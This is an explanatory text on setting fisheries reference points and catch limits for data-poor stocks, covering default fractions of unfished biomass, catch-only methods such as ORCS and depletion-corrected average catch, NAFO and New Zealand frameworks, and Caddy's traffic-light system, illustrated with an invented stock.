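If managers cannot find a similar stock to borrow from, they can use a default, which is a fraction or multiplier that scientists have derived from many well-studied stocks for use on any stock. Common defaults are a limit at 20% of unfished biomass (B0) and a fishing mortality (F) equal to natural mortality (M). Defaults require very little data, but an average over many stocks may not suit any single stock well.

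### Limits on biomass and spawning

FAO derives the limit of 20% of B0 from a survey of 91 data sets from Europe and North America, which compared the size of spawning stocks with the number of young fish they produced. The survey pointed to a limit of 20% for stocks of average resilience and 30% for little-known stocks. For the invented stock, with a B0 of 10,000 tonnes, these limits are 2,000 and 3,000 tonnes. On this evidence, a manager who knows almost nothing about a stock should start from 30%, although 20% is the better-known figure.

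The survey appears to be Mace and Sissenwine's from 1993. If so, its percentages originally referred to spawning per recruit, which is the weight of spawning fish that one young fish contributes, on average, over its life. Fishing shortens lives, which reduces this weight. Scientists express what is left as a percentage of the unfished value, and F40% is the fishing mortality that leaves 40%. To calculate F40%, they need to know the stock's growth, maturity and natural mortality, but not its history.

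If fish stopped growing once they matured and boats caught only mature fish, the percentage would be M/(M + F). With an M of 0.2 a year, F40% would be 0.3. Most fish keep growing, so fishing also removes the heavy old spawners. If the fish in the invented stock mature at two thirds of their maximum length and approach that length at a rate (the growth coefficient, K) of 0.2 a year, F40% is about 0.2, which happens to equal the stock's FMSY.

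The choice of 40% came from simulations. According to FAO, Clark found in 1991 that stocks of northern bottom-dwelling fish would yield at least 75% of MSY if their spawning biomass stayed between 20% and 60% of its unfished level. An F that keeps spawning per recruit at about 35% of its unfished level would hold them in that range. Clark later raised the figure to about 40% to allow for good and bad years of recruitment. In 1994, Mace recommended F40% as the target for stocks where the relation between spawners and recruits is unknown.

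A given percentage of spawning per recruit does not generally leave the same percentage of B0, because a smaller stock also produces fewer recruits. In the common Beverton–Holt model of recruitment, the long-run biomass is

B/B0 = (4hs − (1 − h)) / (5h − 1)

where s is the remaining share of spawning per recruit and h is steepness.

| Steepness | Biomass at F40% (share of B0) | Biomass at F20% (share of B0) |
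|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 35% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 |

With a steepness of 0.5, F40% holds the stock at the 20% limit, and F20% wipes it out. Anyone using the default therefore still needs to know steepness, which is one of the hardest quantities to estimate. FAO cites a comparison in which cod and most flatfish could replace themselves at low percentages, while some open-water species needed 40 to 60%. Most of the data came from higher latitudes, and FAO warns against using the results elsewhere.

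In 1994, Myers and colleagues tested eight methods of setting biomass limits on 74 stocks with more than 20 years of data each. Four of the methods set the limit at 20% of an estimated B0, and two set it where expected recruitment falls to half its maximum. No method worked for every stock, so they proposed checking whether, on logarithmic scales, recruitment rises more steeply with spawning biomass below the limit than above it. If the slope is steeper above, the limit is probably too low. Managers of a poorly known stock cannot run this check because they lack such a record.

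### Fishing rates based on natural mortality

In the 1960s and 1970s, many fisheries opened on stocks for which scientists had only one or two exploratory surveys. Gulland offered them the formula that New Zealand later used for orange roughy, MSY = 0.5 × M × B0. The general version is

MSY = x × M × B0, with x = (FMSY/M) × (BMSY/B0)

Gulland's x of 0.5 assumes that FMSY equals M, but FAO found little evidence of this equality in many stocks. Beddington and Cooke concluded in 1983 that x is generally below 0.5, and other scientists suggested 0.32 to 0.44 for tropical shrimp. Caddy and Csirke calculated x for 11 stocks, and their results ranged from 0.33 up to 4 or more. Shrimp and sardines, which do not live long, were at the bottom of this range, and two northern bottom-dwelling predators with low natural mortality were at the top.

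In 1992, Patterson analysed several stocks of small open-water fish and found that they could sustain an x of no more than 0.33. If BMSY is half of B0, that means an F of two thirds of M, so fishing causes 40% of all deaths. Caddy drew on this result in *Deciding on Precautionary Management Measures for a Stock* (1999) and proposed that a precautionary catch limit should stay below x × M × B0, with x "significantly lower than the 0.5 used by Gulland".

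The factor matters most for short-lived fish because the formula gives them the largest catches. With an M of 0.8, Gulland's version gives an annual catch of 40% of B0, while Patterson's gives 26%. The evidence against 0.5 is also strongest for these stocks. But long-lived fish are not necessarily safer. Orange roughy have an M of 0.045, and the later estimate of their sustainable catch, 1 to 2% of B0, implies an x of only 0.22 to 0.44.

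In 2012, Zhou and colleagues compared FMSY with M across 245 species. They estimated FMSY at 0.87 times M for bony fish and 0.41 times M for sharks and rays, which produce few young and so replace their losses slowly.

New Zealand used another formula for new fisheries, 0.25 × F0.1 × B0. F0.1 is the fishing mortality at which a small increase in fishing adds a tenth as much catch per young fish as the same increase would add in an unfished stock. For the invented stock, with the growth described above, F0.1 is about 0.245. The table applies five defaults to this stock, with BMSY set at half of B0 where a default needs it.

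| Default | F per year | Catch per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gulland, x = 0.5 | 0.20 | 1,000 |
| Zhou, bony fish | 0.174 | 870 |
| Patterson, x = 0.33 | 0.132 | 660 |
| New Zealand, new fisheries | – | 610 |
| Zhou, sharks and rays | 0.082 | 410 |

The largest catch is nearly two and a half times the smallest, although every row uses the same M and B0. Gulland's answer is right only because the invented stock has an FMSY equal to M. If the stock's growth rate, r, were 0.2 instead of 0.4, its MSY would be 500 tonnes, and a fixed catch at any of the first four levels would deplete it.

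### How managers adopted the defaults

New Zealand gave its scientists ranges instead of single numbers. The Ministry of Fisheries' *Operational Guidelines for New Zealand's Harvest Strategy Standard* (2007) sort stocks by productivity and give each class a default for BMSY and one for FMSY:

| Productivity | BMSY (share of B0) | FMSY |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20–35% | F20%–F35% |
| Medium | 30–45% | F30%–F45% |
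| Low | 35–50% | F40%–F55% |
| Very low | More than 45% | Below F45% |

Scientists choose a point within the range according to the stock's traits and their uncertainty about its productivity. Different traits can put the same stock in different productivity classes. The invented stock counts as highly productive based on its r of 0.4, which gives a BMSY of 2,000 to 3,500 tonnes, but as medium based on its M of 0.2, which gives 3,000 to 4,500 tonnes. Its true BMSY is 5,000 tonnes, above both ranges.

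The boundaries between the classes are also uncertain. The guidelines include two sets, one from an FAO working group and one that Musick published in 1999. A fish with a maximum age of 12 is highly productive under the first and unproductive under the second. The ministry said its table of defaults was subject to review and expected to modify it continually, as the treaty requires for provisional values.

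Where scientists cannot estimate biomass, the guidelines let them use a "conceptual proxy". They can choose a past period when both catches and catch rates were high and use the catch rate from that period as the target, as New Zealand did for rock lobster. The ministry warned that this fails if boats can keep up high catch rates on a depleted stock, or if their gear has improved since then.

Alaska's groundfish managers use six tiers of formulas, each needing less information than the one before. The Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems*, which describes the rules as of 2019, describes tier 5 as covering stocks with reliable estimates of only biomass and M. Fishing at F = M counts as overfishing, and scientists may recommend an F of at most 0.75 × M. For the invented stock at 5,000 tonnes, the overfishing level is 1,000 tonnes and the maximum recommended catch is 750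 tonnes. Tier 6 covers stocks with only a catch history.

Tier 5 has no target or limit for biomass, so the permitted F stays the same as the stock shrinks. At 1,400 tonnes, the invented stock could still be fished at an F of 0.15, for a catch of 210 tonnes. In tier 3, scientists also know F40% and the corresponding biomass, and the permitted F falls once the stock drops below that biomass. If that biomass is 4,000 tonnes and F40% is 0.2, the highest F at 1,400 tonnes is 0.063, and the catch is 88 tonnes. The rule for the less-known stock is therefore much less cautious at low biomass, even though it starts with a lower F.

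The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages tuna, chooses the type of limit according to how much scientists know about a stock. If they have a reliable estimate of steepness, the limits are FMSY and BMSY. If they lack one but know growth, maturity and natural mortality well, the limits are 20% of unfished spawning biomass and a fishing mortality based on spawning per recruit. If they know less than that, the commission uses only the 20% limit. It applies the 20% limit to its main tunas, including skipjack and yellowfin, because their steepness is still uncertain after decades of data collection. In New Zealand, by contrast, a stock's productivity determines the value of the reference point.

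### NAFO's framework of 2025

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages fishing on the high seas east of Canada. In the framework that NAFO (2025) adopted in September 2025, every reference point is a fraction of FMSY or BMSY:

| Reference point | Default | Invented stock |
|---|---|---|
| Flim, the limit on fishing | FMSY | 0.20 |
| Ftarget | 0.85 × FMSY | 0.17 |
| Btrigger, where extra caution begins | 0.75 × BMSY | 3,750 tonnes |
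| Blim, the limit on biomass | 0.30 × BMSY | 1,500 tonnes |

NAFO calls these values, "or their best proxies", a first step. It also allows a gradual approach where the framework would change catch limits substantially or where a stock has no reference points yet.

A stock above Btrigger is in the Healthy Zone. Below Blim it is in the Critical Zone, where F should be as low as possible. In between, in the Cautious Zone, NAFO sets an upper and a lower curve for F that meet at both ends, so the space between them has the shape of a leaf. If b is how far the stock has climbed from Blim (0) to Btrigger (1), the formulas simplify to

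upper F = Ftarget × 1.5b / (0.5 + b)

lower F = Ftarget × 0.5b / (1.5 − b)

Halfway up, at 2,625 tonnes for the invented stock, the default fractions allow F to be anywhere from 25% to 75% of the target. The catch could therefore be about 110 to 335 tonnes, which leaves a threefold range to negotiate. Managers should choose within that range according to whether the stock is growing and how close it is to Blim.

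NAFO's limit is lower than most. The invented stock would be in NAFO's Critical Zone at 1,400 tonnes but not at 1,600. Australia decided in 2007 to close target fisheries for its federally managed stocks below 20% of B0, or 2,000 tonnes here. New Zealand would require a formal rebuilding plan below half of BMSY, or 2,500 tonnes, and in the ministry's illustration would consider closure at a quarter of BMSY, or 1,250 tonnes. The US Pacific council's default rule, as the ministry described it, stopped fishing only at 10% of B0, or 1,000 tonnes. These authorities had access to much the same research, so their limits differ because each accepts a different level of risk.

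Cod on the Flemish Cap, a bank east of Newfoundland, shows what the multiplier on FMSY achieves. NAFO's *Scientific Council Meeting* (2025) gives these projections:

| F in 2026 | Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance that F exceeds FMSY | Chance that biomass is below Btrigger in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMSY | 21,362 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.85 × FMSY | 18,774 | 16% | 73% |
| 0.75 × FMSY | 16,948 | 5% | 61% |

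Fishing at 0.85 instead of 1.0 times FMSY reduces the catch by 12% and the risk of overfishing from one in two to about one in six. But the stock would still probably leave the Healthy Zone within a year. The European Union asked what catch would give the stock a 60% chance of staying in the zone, and the answer was 14,037 tonnes, a quarter less than the catch at the default target.

Cod has a full assessment, but for stocks with only a survey, scientists had to choose proxies for BMSY (NAFO, 2025). If they treat an average survey catch of 40 kilograms per tow, from a period when the stock was doing well, as BMSY, then Blim is 12 kilograms per tow and Btrigger is 30. Managers can then see which zone the stock is in, but not how it will respond to a given catch.

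This problem arose with redfish in Division 3O, on the Grand Banks. The survey-based assessment put the stock in the Critical Zone, with fishing 13% above the limit, but scientists could not project the stock forward. They advised keeping catches at the lowest possible level. NAFO's managers wanted a range of options with the risk of each, and the scientists asked in reply how to give advice without projections. In April 2026 the managers still had no answer, and Canada agreed to draft one.

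### The squid without reference points

Northern shortfin squid off eastern Canada had no reference points when NAFO revised its framework, and in 2025 the managers asked the Scientific Council to develop them. NAFO assigns each stock to a designated expert, and the post for squid became vacant that year. In September the council reported that it could not carry out a full assessment or calculate reference points until somebody filled the post.

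The council updated the catches and survey indices and found no significant change in the stock, whose productivity remained low. It repeated its 2022 advice to catch between 19,000 and 34,000 tonnes a year. This range works as a provisional catch limit, but it is not a reference point, because no biomass or fishing rate triggers a cut in catches.

A working group was due to meet in May 2026 to complete the missing reference points for stocks with full assessments that year. NAFO (2026) reported that it cancelled the meeting because the group had no chair. In June, the council postponed its work on squid to September, according to NAFO's *Report of the Scientific Council Meeting* (2026). The expert's post was still vacant, and the council classified the size of the stock as unknown. The managers had again asked for the missing values.

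Squid are also a hard case for the defaults. They live for about a year, so the stock consists almost entirely of new recruits, and average unfished biomass is a poor guide to the coming season. Their natural mortality is very high, so setting F = M would allow extremely heavy fishing. Someone would have to decide which proxy makes sense. Under paragraph 6 of Annex II, poor information is a reason to set a provisional value, but the immediate obstacle for squid was a lack of staff. White hake, another NAFO stock without a designated expert, did not get reference points in June 2025 for the same reason.

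### Hilborn's criticism

Hilborn (2002) argued in *The Dark Side of Reference Points* that defaults of this kind can do harm even where data are plentiful. Two of New Zealand's most important commercial species, snapper and rock lobster, had been at roughly 10% of B0 or less for 30 years but still produced close to their maximum yield. The US Pacific council's "40:10" rule, which reduces the harvest rate once a stock is below 40% of B0 and stops fishing at 10%, would have immediately closed both fisheries as conservation emergencies.

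A default limit derived from other species would have been much too strict for snapper. The assessment put the stock at half of BMSY, with a yield of 92% of the maximum, whereas a stock at that level yields only 75% in the Schaefer model. Snapper were therefore more productive at low biomass than a manager would expect from that model.

Hilborn also objected that defaults are applied to uncertain numbers. A limit set as a fraction of an estimated biomass is no more certain than the estimate. Managers need the current biomass, B0 and a reference harvest rate, and scientists measure none of these directly. The 1997 and 1998 assessments of sablefish on the US west coast differed tenfold in their estimates of stock size, mainly because the second team rejected assumptions that the first had accepted.

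Hilborn's other main complaint was about how scientists spend their time. The Pacific council had just spent several years, with workshops and a dozen papers, reconsidering its default harvest rate for rockfish. Hilborn called this work a "displacement activity". Meanwhile, the council surveyed the continental shelf only once every three years, and boats were discarding valuable fish. In Hilborn's experience, few assessments compared alternative policies or projected what would happen under different catches. Hilborn proposed using simple, pre-tested rules that respond directly to data such as catch rates, as New Zealand had done for rock lobster.

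This criticism of defaults can be partly answered. Scientists knew that snapper and rock lobster were safe at 10% of B0 because they had decades of data. Without those data, they could not have told either stock from one about to collapse, and a needless closure is easier to reverse than a collapse. Hilborn accepted that taking the harvest rate from other species was correct when a stock's own data could not supply it. According to the ministry's guidelines, a default can even be more credible than a stock's own estimate if that estimate depends on an unsupported guess at steepness.

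Fisheries bodies have also since taken some of the criticism into account. New Zealand's guidelines allow catch rates to be used as targets, and NAFO asks its scientists to show the risks of several levels of fishing, as they did for Flemish Cap cod. For Greenland halibut, NAFO uses a rule to set the catch from survey results, and scientists tested that rule under 14 scenarios.

But tested rules need more expertise than defaults. NAFO's scientists have tried since 2023 to build a similar test for redfish in Divisions 3L and 3N. By June 2026, their models still could not reproduce the full rise in the surveys between 2010 and 2015, and the council gave the work a lower priority than in-depth reviews of its existing assessments. Hilborn's alternative is probably better where scientists can carry it out, but for a stock with no assigned expert, a default fraction of a survey index may be the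 only reference point managers can get soon.

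## Setting a catch limit from catch history alone

For many stocks, managers have no survey, only a record of what boats have caught. In the United States, they must set a catch limit anyway. In 2006 overfishing was still widespread there and most overfished stocks had not recovered, so Congress amended the main fisheries law, the Magnuson–Stevens Act. The amendment required an annual catch limit for almost every federally managed stock, by 2010 where overfishing was occurring and by 2011 for the rest.

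To set the limit, scientists normally start from the overfishing limit, the catch that FMSY would yield at the current biomass, and reduce it to allow for uncertainty. The regional council that manages the fishery may not set the annual limit above the result. The chance of overfishing must not exceed 50%. This procedure needs an estimate of biomass. For stocks without one, the official 2009 guidelines suggested only "reasonable proxies", according to *Calculating Acceptable Biological Catch for Stocks That Have Reliable Catch Data Only* (Berkson, Barbieri and colleagues, 2011), the report of a working group that tried to supply the missing guidance.

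By July 2013 the eight regional councils had 371 annual limits in place, some for single stocks and some for groups of stocks. They had set 193 of these, or 52%, with catch-only methods. These methods were used for all 67 limits in the Caribbean and 79 of 102 in the western Pacific, but only one of 33 in New England.

### Average catch times a fixed factor

Most of the 193 limits came from the simplest method, which multiplies an average of past catches by a fixed factor. Restrepo and colleagues formalised it in 1998 in technical guidance for the US government. Scientists average the catches from a period in which the stock seemed stable, then multiply by 0.75 if they judge the stock to be above BMSY, by 0.5 if they judge it to be below BMSY but not overfished, and by 0.25 if they judge it overfished. The 0.75 comes from simulations in which fishing at 75% of FMSY, rather than at FMSY, reduced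 the catch very little. Those simulations support multiplying past catches by 0.75 only if the average was close to what fishing at FMSY would have yielded.

Suppose managers know only that boats land 900 tonnes a year from the invented stock, and they assume it is healthy. The catch limit is then 675 tonnes, a quarter less than the current catch. If the stock weighs 6,000 or 3,000 tonnes, it produces more than 675 tonnes a year and will grow. If it weighs 2,000 tonnes, it produces only 640 tonnes a year and will keep shrinking despite the lower catch.

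Restrepo and colleagues meant the method as a short-term fix, and nobody had tested the multipliers. Berkson and colleagues found that many councils nevertheless used a single factor for every stock, whatever its condition. The averaging periods ranged from one year to 18, and some lay more than 30 years in the past. If scientists use recent catches instead, each limit lowers the average they use to calculate the next one. Starting from 900 tonnes, five rounds of multiplying by 0.75 would reduce the limit to 214 tonnes, even if the stock did not change.

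New Zealand has used a version in which the factor depends on natural mortality (M). It falls from 1.0 for stocks with M below 0.05 to 0.6 for those with M above 0.35, because short-lived stocks fluctuate more. The factor for the invented stock would be 0.8.

*Managing non-target, data-poor species using catch limits*, by Reuter, Conners and colleagues, describes Alaska's tier 6, in which the overfishing level was the average catch from 1978 to 1995 and the recommended catch was 75% of that average. Such an average can be a poor guide to the size of a stock. Crews caught octopus, for example, mainly in pots set for cod, and they kept only 10 to 20% of it from 1997 to 2002 but more than half from 2003 to 2006. Past catches therefore depended on the cod fishery and the price of octopus as well as on the number of octopuses. Scientists could not easily switch to a biomass estimate, because octopuses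 caught in the survey trawl averaged less than 2 kilograms, while those caught in the pots averaged 12.

### Scoring a stock from what people know about it

Berkson and colleagues wanted a better basis for choosing the multiplier. They drew up a table of attributes that experts can score without an assessment, from 1 (suggesting light fishing) to 3 (suggesting heavy fishing). A fish worth less than $1 a pound scores 1 for value, for example, and one worth more than $2.25 scores 3. Other attributes include whether boats target the species, whether it gathers in schools, how much of its habitat they can reach and whether assessed stocks in the same fishery are overfished. The average score determines the multiplier:

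| Average score | Category | Overfishing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Lightly exploited | 2.0 × past catch |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | Moderately exploited | 1.0 × past catch |
| Above 2.5 | Heavily exploited | 0.5 × past catch |

The multipliers come from a production model in which BMSY is 40% of B0. A stock in this model yields at least 80% of MSY anywhere between 19% and 65% of B0, so the group argued that managers can do fairly well without knowing a stock's exact condition. For stocks between 5% and 20% of B0, the catch has to fall by about half, on average, to bring fishing down to FMSY. For stocks between 66% and 90%, the catch could roughly double before reaching MSY. Managers then make a further cut, ranging in the group's examples from 10% for productive stocks to 50% for unproductive ones.

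The group hoped that the scores would put more than 70% of stocks in the right category. Free, Jensen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The refined ORCS approach* (ORCS stands for "only reliable catch stocks") on 193 stocks with full assessments. They scored each stock on an expanded table of 14 attributes and compared the resulting category with the one from its assessment. According to the assessments, 68 stocks were underexploited (biomass above 1.5 times BMSY), 95 were fully exploited, and 30 were overexploited (biomass below half of BMSY).

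The scoring table classed 190 of the 193 stocks as fully exploited, the middle category. It classed the other three as overexploited, which was correct for weakfish off the US mid-Atlantic coast but wrong for haddock in the Gulf of Maine and bluenose in New Zealand. In total it classed 94 stocks correctly, one fewer than if it had called every stock fully exploited. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.0001. Free and colleagues concluded that managers should not use the original method, at least in this fixed form. Experts could in principle have adjusted the weights and cut-offs by judgement, but the method would then have changed with each user, and nobody could have tested it.

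The failure comes largely from averaging. For a mean below 1.5, the 14 scores must add up to less than 21, only seven points above the minimum of 14. Every stock in the test scored 2 for body shape, and nearly all scored 3 for accessible habitat, so most stocks used up three of those seven points regardless of how heavily they were fished. Free and colleagues suggested that cut-offs of 1.75 and 2.25 might work better.

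They then replaced the average with boosted classification trees, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of small decision trees and weights each attribute based on the data. They trained it on 155 of the stocks and tested it on the other 38. It classified 74% of stocks correctly in both sets, with a kappa of 0.56. Price was the most informative attribute and accounted for a third of the predictive power. Rarity in the catch was a sign of depletion, although in the original table it had counted as a sign of light fishing.

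But the refined method recognised only half of the overexploited stocks in the test set, which contained about six of them. These are the stocks for which a mistake does the most harm. Free and colleagues also chose new catch statistics by comparing past catches with the overfishing limits from full assessments:

| Predicted category | Catch statistic | Median multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Underexploited | 90th percentile of the whole record | 1.90 |
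| Fully exploited | 25th percentile of the last 10 years | 2.16 |
| Overexploited | 10th percentile of the whole record | 1.56 |

With these multipliers, the calculated limit was too high for 56% of fully exploited stocks and 45% of overexploited ones. Slightly smaller multipliers brought the share of stocks with excessive limits below the legal maximum of 50% in every category, although some limits were still more than five times too high. Free and colleagues consider the method useful when nothing better is possible and managers can accept some lost catch. Stocks with full assessments tend to be more valuable and in better condition than those without, so the method may do worse on the unassessed stocks that need it.

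### Correcting the average for depletion

An average catch overstates what a stock can sustain if part of the catch came from running the stock down. MacCall (2009), in *Depletion-corrected average catch*, treats that part as a one-time windfall and converts it into years of sustainable production. If the biomass has fallen by a share Δ of B0, the windfall is Δ × B0. A year's sustainable production is roughly FMSY × BMSY, or FMSY × 0.4 × B0 if BMSY is 40% of B0. When the windfall is divided by the yearly production, B0 cancels out, which leaves

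sustainable catch = total catch / (n + Δ / (0.4 × FMSY))

where n is the number of years in the record. Scientists usually estimate FMSY as 0.6 to 1.0 times natural mortality.

Suppose boats start fishing the invented stock when its biomass is 10,000 tonnes and take 1,100 tonnes a year for 20 years. In the Schaefer model, the biomass falls to about 4,900 tonnes, so Δ is about 0.5. With FMSY at 0.2, the windfall equals 6.25 years of production. The formula divides the total catch of 22,000 tonnes by 26.25 years, which gives 838 tonnes a year. The plain average of 1,100 tonnes is above the MSY of 1,000 tonnes and would eventually wipe out the stock, while 838 tonnes is sustainable.

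*Depletion-Adjusted Average Catch*, a draft by MacCall (2007), describes a method for finding a moderately high catch with little chance of greatly exceeding MSY, rather than for estimating MSY itself. For widow rockfish, the method gave a median of 6,849 tonnes, against an estimated MSY of 8,300. New England's scientists declined to use it to calculate an overfishing limit for deep-sea red crab, because that limit has to reflect MSY. Surveys had also found no change in the crab's abundance between 1974 and 2005, so there was no depletion to correct for, and the scientists used the average landings instead.

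The formula fails for a stock that is already severely depleted. If boats take 1,300 tonnes a year from the invented stock for 18 years, the catch stays constant while the biomass falls to about 1,270 tonnes. The formula gives 809 tonnes a year even if managers know the depletion exactly. At that size the stock produces only about 440 tonnes a year, so catching 809 would wipe it out in the third year. The method is also unsuitable for short-lived fish. With an M of 0.8, a fall of half of B0 equals less than two years of production, so the correction hardly matters. Berkson and colleagues therefore advise against the method for stocks with an M above 0.2.

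### Reconstructing the stock from its catches

If scientists have every year's catch since fishing began, they can use depletion-based stock reduction analysis. A computer randomly draws values for natural mortality (M), the ratio of FMSY to M, the ratio of BMSY to B0 (the unfished biomass), and the share of B0 that remains. It then searches for the B0 at which the recorded catches would have reduced the stock to that share, and discards combinations in which the stock would have died out. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible overfishing limits.

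The share that remains has a large effect on the result. The table uses the 20 years of 1,100 tonnes from above and holds the growth rate, r, at its true value of 0.4. All figures except the first column are in tonnes:

| Assumed share of B0 left | B0 that fits | MSY | Overfishing limit now | Depletion-corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9,100 | 910 | 550 | 765 |
| 50% | 10,100 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 838 |
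| 70% | 13,000 | 1,300 | 1,800 | 926 |

The estimate of MSY rises by about 40% from the top row to the bottom, but the overfishing limit more than triples, because that limit depends on how many fish are in the sea now. The simpler formula is much less sensitive to the guess, so a manager who has little idea of the stock's condition may be better off using it, even though the working group ranks stock reduction analysis higher.

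In a comparison with 31 full assessments, stock reduction analysis was largely unbiased for vulnerable species other than flatfish. Its limits for flatfish were generally too low, at 0.55 times those from the full assessments. The Pacific council adjusted for these biases and used the method for 42 groundfish stocks. Its scientists treated the results as four times as uncertain as those of a full assessment.

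Other catch-only models work in a similar way. *A simple method for estimating MSY from catch and resilience* (Martell and Froese, 2012) estimated MSY from catches, the resilience of the species and rough assumptions about the stock's size in the first and last years. It reported excellent agreement with 146 estimates from full assessments. But a method can estimate MSY well and still misjudge whether a stock is depleted. When Free and colleagues used this model, known as CMSY, to classify 37 of their test stocks, it was right for 41%, with a kappa of 0.15. Calling every stock fully exploited would have been right about half the time. CMSY was still the best of the six existing catch-only methods they tried, while their own refined scoring was right for 73%. The developers of one of the six had warned against using it for individual stocks.

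*Blood from a stone* (Free, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) and other later tests found that these methods performed worse under closer scrutiny. Scientists also can't easily tell when the result for a particular stock is bad. They normally check a model by hiding some observations and predicting them, but a catch-only model's only observations are the catches, which it already uses as inputs.

### A constant catch with periodic cuts

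ICES gives advice for most stocks in its categories 5 and 6 without estimating depletion. It advises the same catch as before and usually cuts the figure by 20% every three years. For some stocks, including many sharks and rays, it advises no catch at all. ICES published 22 pieces of advice for these two categories in 2022.

This approach dates from 2012, and ICES calls it precautionary, but nobody had tested it until a workshop in October 2023. The workshop's simulations, which Amorim and colleagues describe in its report, applied the rule to 29 artificial stocks with different life histories and counted how often each fell below its biomass limit. ICES accepts a 5% risk of this. For some stocks the risk stayed above 50% because the catch fell too slowly to prevent a collapse. For others the rule was needlessly strict, since the catch can never rise again and eventually reaches zero even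 as the stock recovers.

The invented stock shows both failures. Suppose boats have been landing 900 tonnes a year and the first cut reduces this to 720. If the stock weighs 1,500 tonnes, it produces 510 tonnes in the first year and less each year after that. It dies out in the fifth year, even with a second cut in the fourth. If the stock weighs 6,000 tonnes, it grows from the start, but after five cuts boats are allowed only 295 tonnes a year from a stock that could yield 1,000.

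The workshop also tried making the cut only when the fish in the catch were small, a sign of heavy fishing. In a test on an artificial pollack stock, the cuts came less often and the stock collapsed after about 15 years on average. For a stock in unknown condition, cutting the catch without waiting for evidence was therefore safer in this case, although it gives up more catch if the stock is healthy.

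### Why catches say little about the number of fish

Catch is roughly fishing mortality times biomass, so a falling catch can mean fewer fish or less fishing. In a well-managed fishery, catch may fall because new rules are working. In the Gulf of Alaska, the price of two skate species rose to match that of cod in 2003, and boats began to target them. Catches soared, then dropped in 2004 and 2005. Reuter and colleagues report that people attributed the drop to lower prices, but at least one skipper who went back for skates in 2004 found far fewer. Trawl surveys later showed that big skate biomass had declined from 2003 to 2007. No one could have distinguished between the two explanations from the catch record alone.

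The catch record may also be wrong. Landings leave out fish that crews throw back dead, and crews often misidentify rare species. Until 2004, Alaska reported skates together with sharks, squid, octopus and sculpins, so scientists had to reconstruct the skate catch from surveys and port samples.

Most of these methods get around the ambiguity by requiring someone to supply the stock's depletion. Scientists normally run an assessment to find that figure, and Berkson and colleagues concede that asking for it at the start seems to undermine the exercise. They answer that every catch-only method needs a similar judgement, and that stock reduction analysis at least expresses it as a range, which can be wide. The range shows the uncertainty without reducing it, and if experts wrongly believe that a stock is healthy, the whole range will be too high.

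### Is a poor limit better than none?

A cap on catches can still prevent harm. If a stock is in reasonable condition and the cap stays near the current catch, catches cannot suddenly expand as they did for skates. For this reason, Berkson and colleagues recommend holding catches steady for moderately exploited stocks, and they note that the law requires a numerical limit even when the data are poor. But the cap has to apply to the right species. Skates already had a catch limit in 2003, but they shared it with the other animals in their group, so it did not stop boats from targeting them.

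The argument is weaker for a stock that is already depleted, since a cap near the current catch may allow the decline to continue. In one set of simulations, methods that used only past catches did worse for most kinds of fish than keeping fishing at its current level. A limit can also remove the pressure to learn more. *The good practices of practicable alchemy in the stock assessment continuum* warns against waiting for enough data, but also describes simple measures that managers never revisited because the measures met the minimum legal requirement. Under the Fish Stocks Agreement, a limit that is never revisited would satisfy the duty to set a provisional value but not the duty to monitor the fishery and revise that value.

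US guidance has since moved away from average catches. Macpherson, Cope and colleagues (2022), in *National Standard 1 Technical Guidance on Managing with ACLs for Data-Limited Stocks*, generally advise against them because they require "exceptional assumptions". They suggest that managers first consider the depletion-corrected average or stock reduction analysis, but accept that an average catch may still be the best scientific information available for some stocks.

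Since 2016, the government's guidelines have also let councils propose an alternative when they cannot calculate or enforce a limit in tonnes or numbers of fish. For example, the catch of a small-scale fishery with hundreds of landing places may be impossible to count in time. The council must still set an annual limit, but can express it as a rate of fishing mortality. The law defines overfishing as a "rate or level of fishing mortality", so such a limit can satisfy the requirement without an estimate of biomass.

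For the invented stock, managers might know that FMSY is about 0.2 but not how many fish there are. They could set the limit at an F of 0.15 and estimate the actual rate each year from the lengths of landed fish. If the estimate reached 0.15, they would respond with closed areas, shorter seasons or limits on each trip. The estimate lags because it reflects fishing over several past years. Macpherson and colleagues argue it may still be more informative than a tonnage that nobody can calculate or monitor properly.

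A council that chooses this route has to document its reasons. Macpherson and colleagues also recommend that it prepare a plan for better data and review the choice every few years. For stocks that lack the data even for a rate, they advise keeping the catch limit despite its weakness, considering more protection such as minimum sizes, closed areas or gear restrictions, and looking for opportunities to collect the missing data.

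## Adjusting catches by survey trends and fish lengths

A survey can help show whether a falling catch reflects fewer fish or less fishing, because scientists fish in the same way every year and record the catch per hour. The resulting biomass index shows whether the stock is growing or shrinking, but not how many tonnes it contains. The lengths of the fish that boats catch give a clue about fishing pressure, since few fish live long enough to grow large when fishing is heavy. Scientists have designed several rules that turn this partial evidence into catch limits.

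### Caddy's traffic lights

Caddy doubted in 1999 that managers of a poorly known fishery should rely on measuring one limit very precisely. The alternative was a board of several crude limits, each with a light that turns from green to red when the fishery crosses it. Caddy's examples include a biomass below 20% of B0, a fishing mortality (F) above two thirds of FMSY, an F above F0.1, and a total mortality so high that few fish survive to spawn even once. Managers and the industry agree beforehand on what to do for each number of red lights:

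| Red lights | Highest catch allowed | Invented stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% of MSY | 750 |
| 2 | 60% of MSY | 600 |
| 3 | 40% of MSY | 400 |
| 4 | 20% of MSY | 200 |
| 5 | Closure | 0 |

Managers could limit fishing effort by the same percentages instead. The system has a set of warnings but no target, and Caddy compared it to a thermostat.

A light can be set without a calculation. Caddy drew up a checklist of about 30 criteria on landings, the environment, the stock and the fishery, which experts and fishers can score as red, orange or green. One possible rule was to show an overall red light if fewer than half the scores were green. Managers could also take a cut-off from a year when the fishery visibly went wrong, because people who remember that year may readily agree not to repeat it. Caddy had already warned in *A Short Review of Precautionary Reference Points* (1998)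 that precise limits achieve nothing if the industry has not agreed to act on them.

The board's weakness is that the same error can turn on several lights. Three of the examples above depend on how fast fish are dying, so one bad estimate of F could turn on all three and cut the allowed catch to 40% of MSY. The percentages also require a figure for MSY, which is a guess for a poorly known stock.

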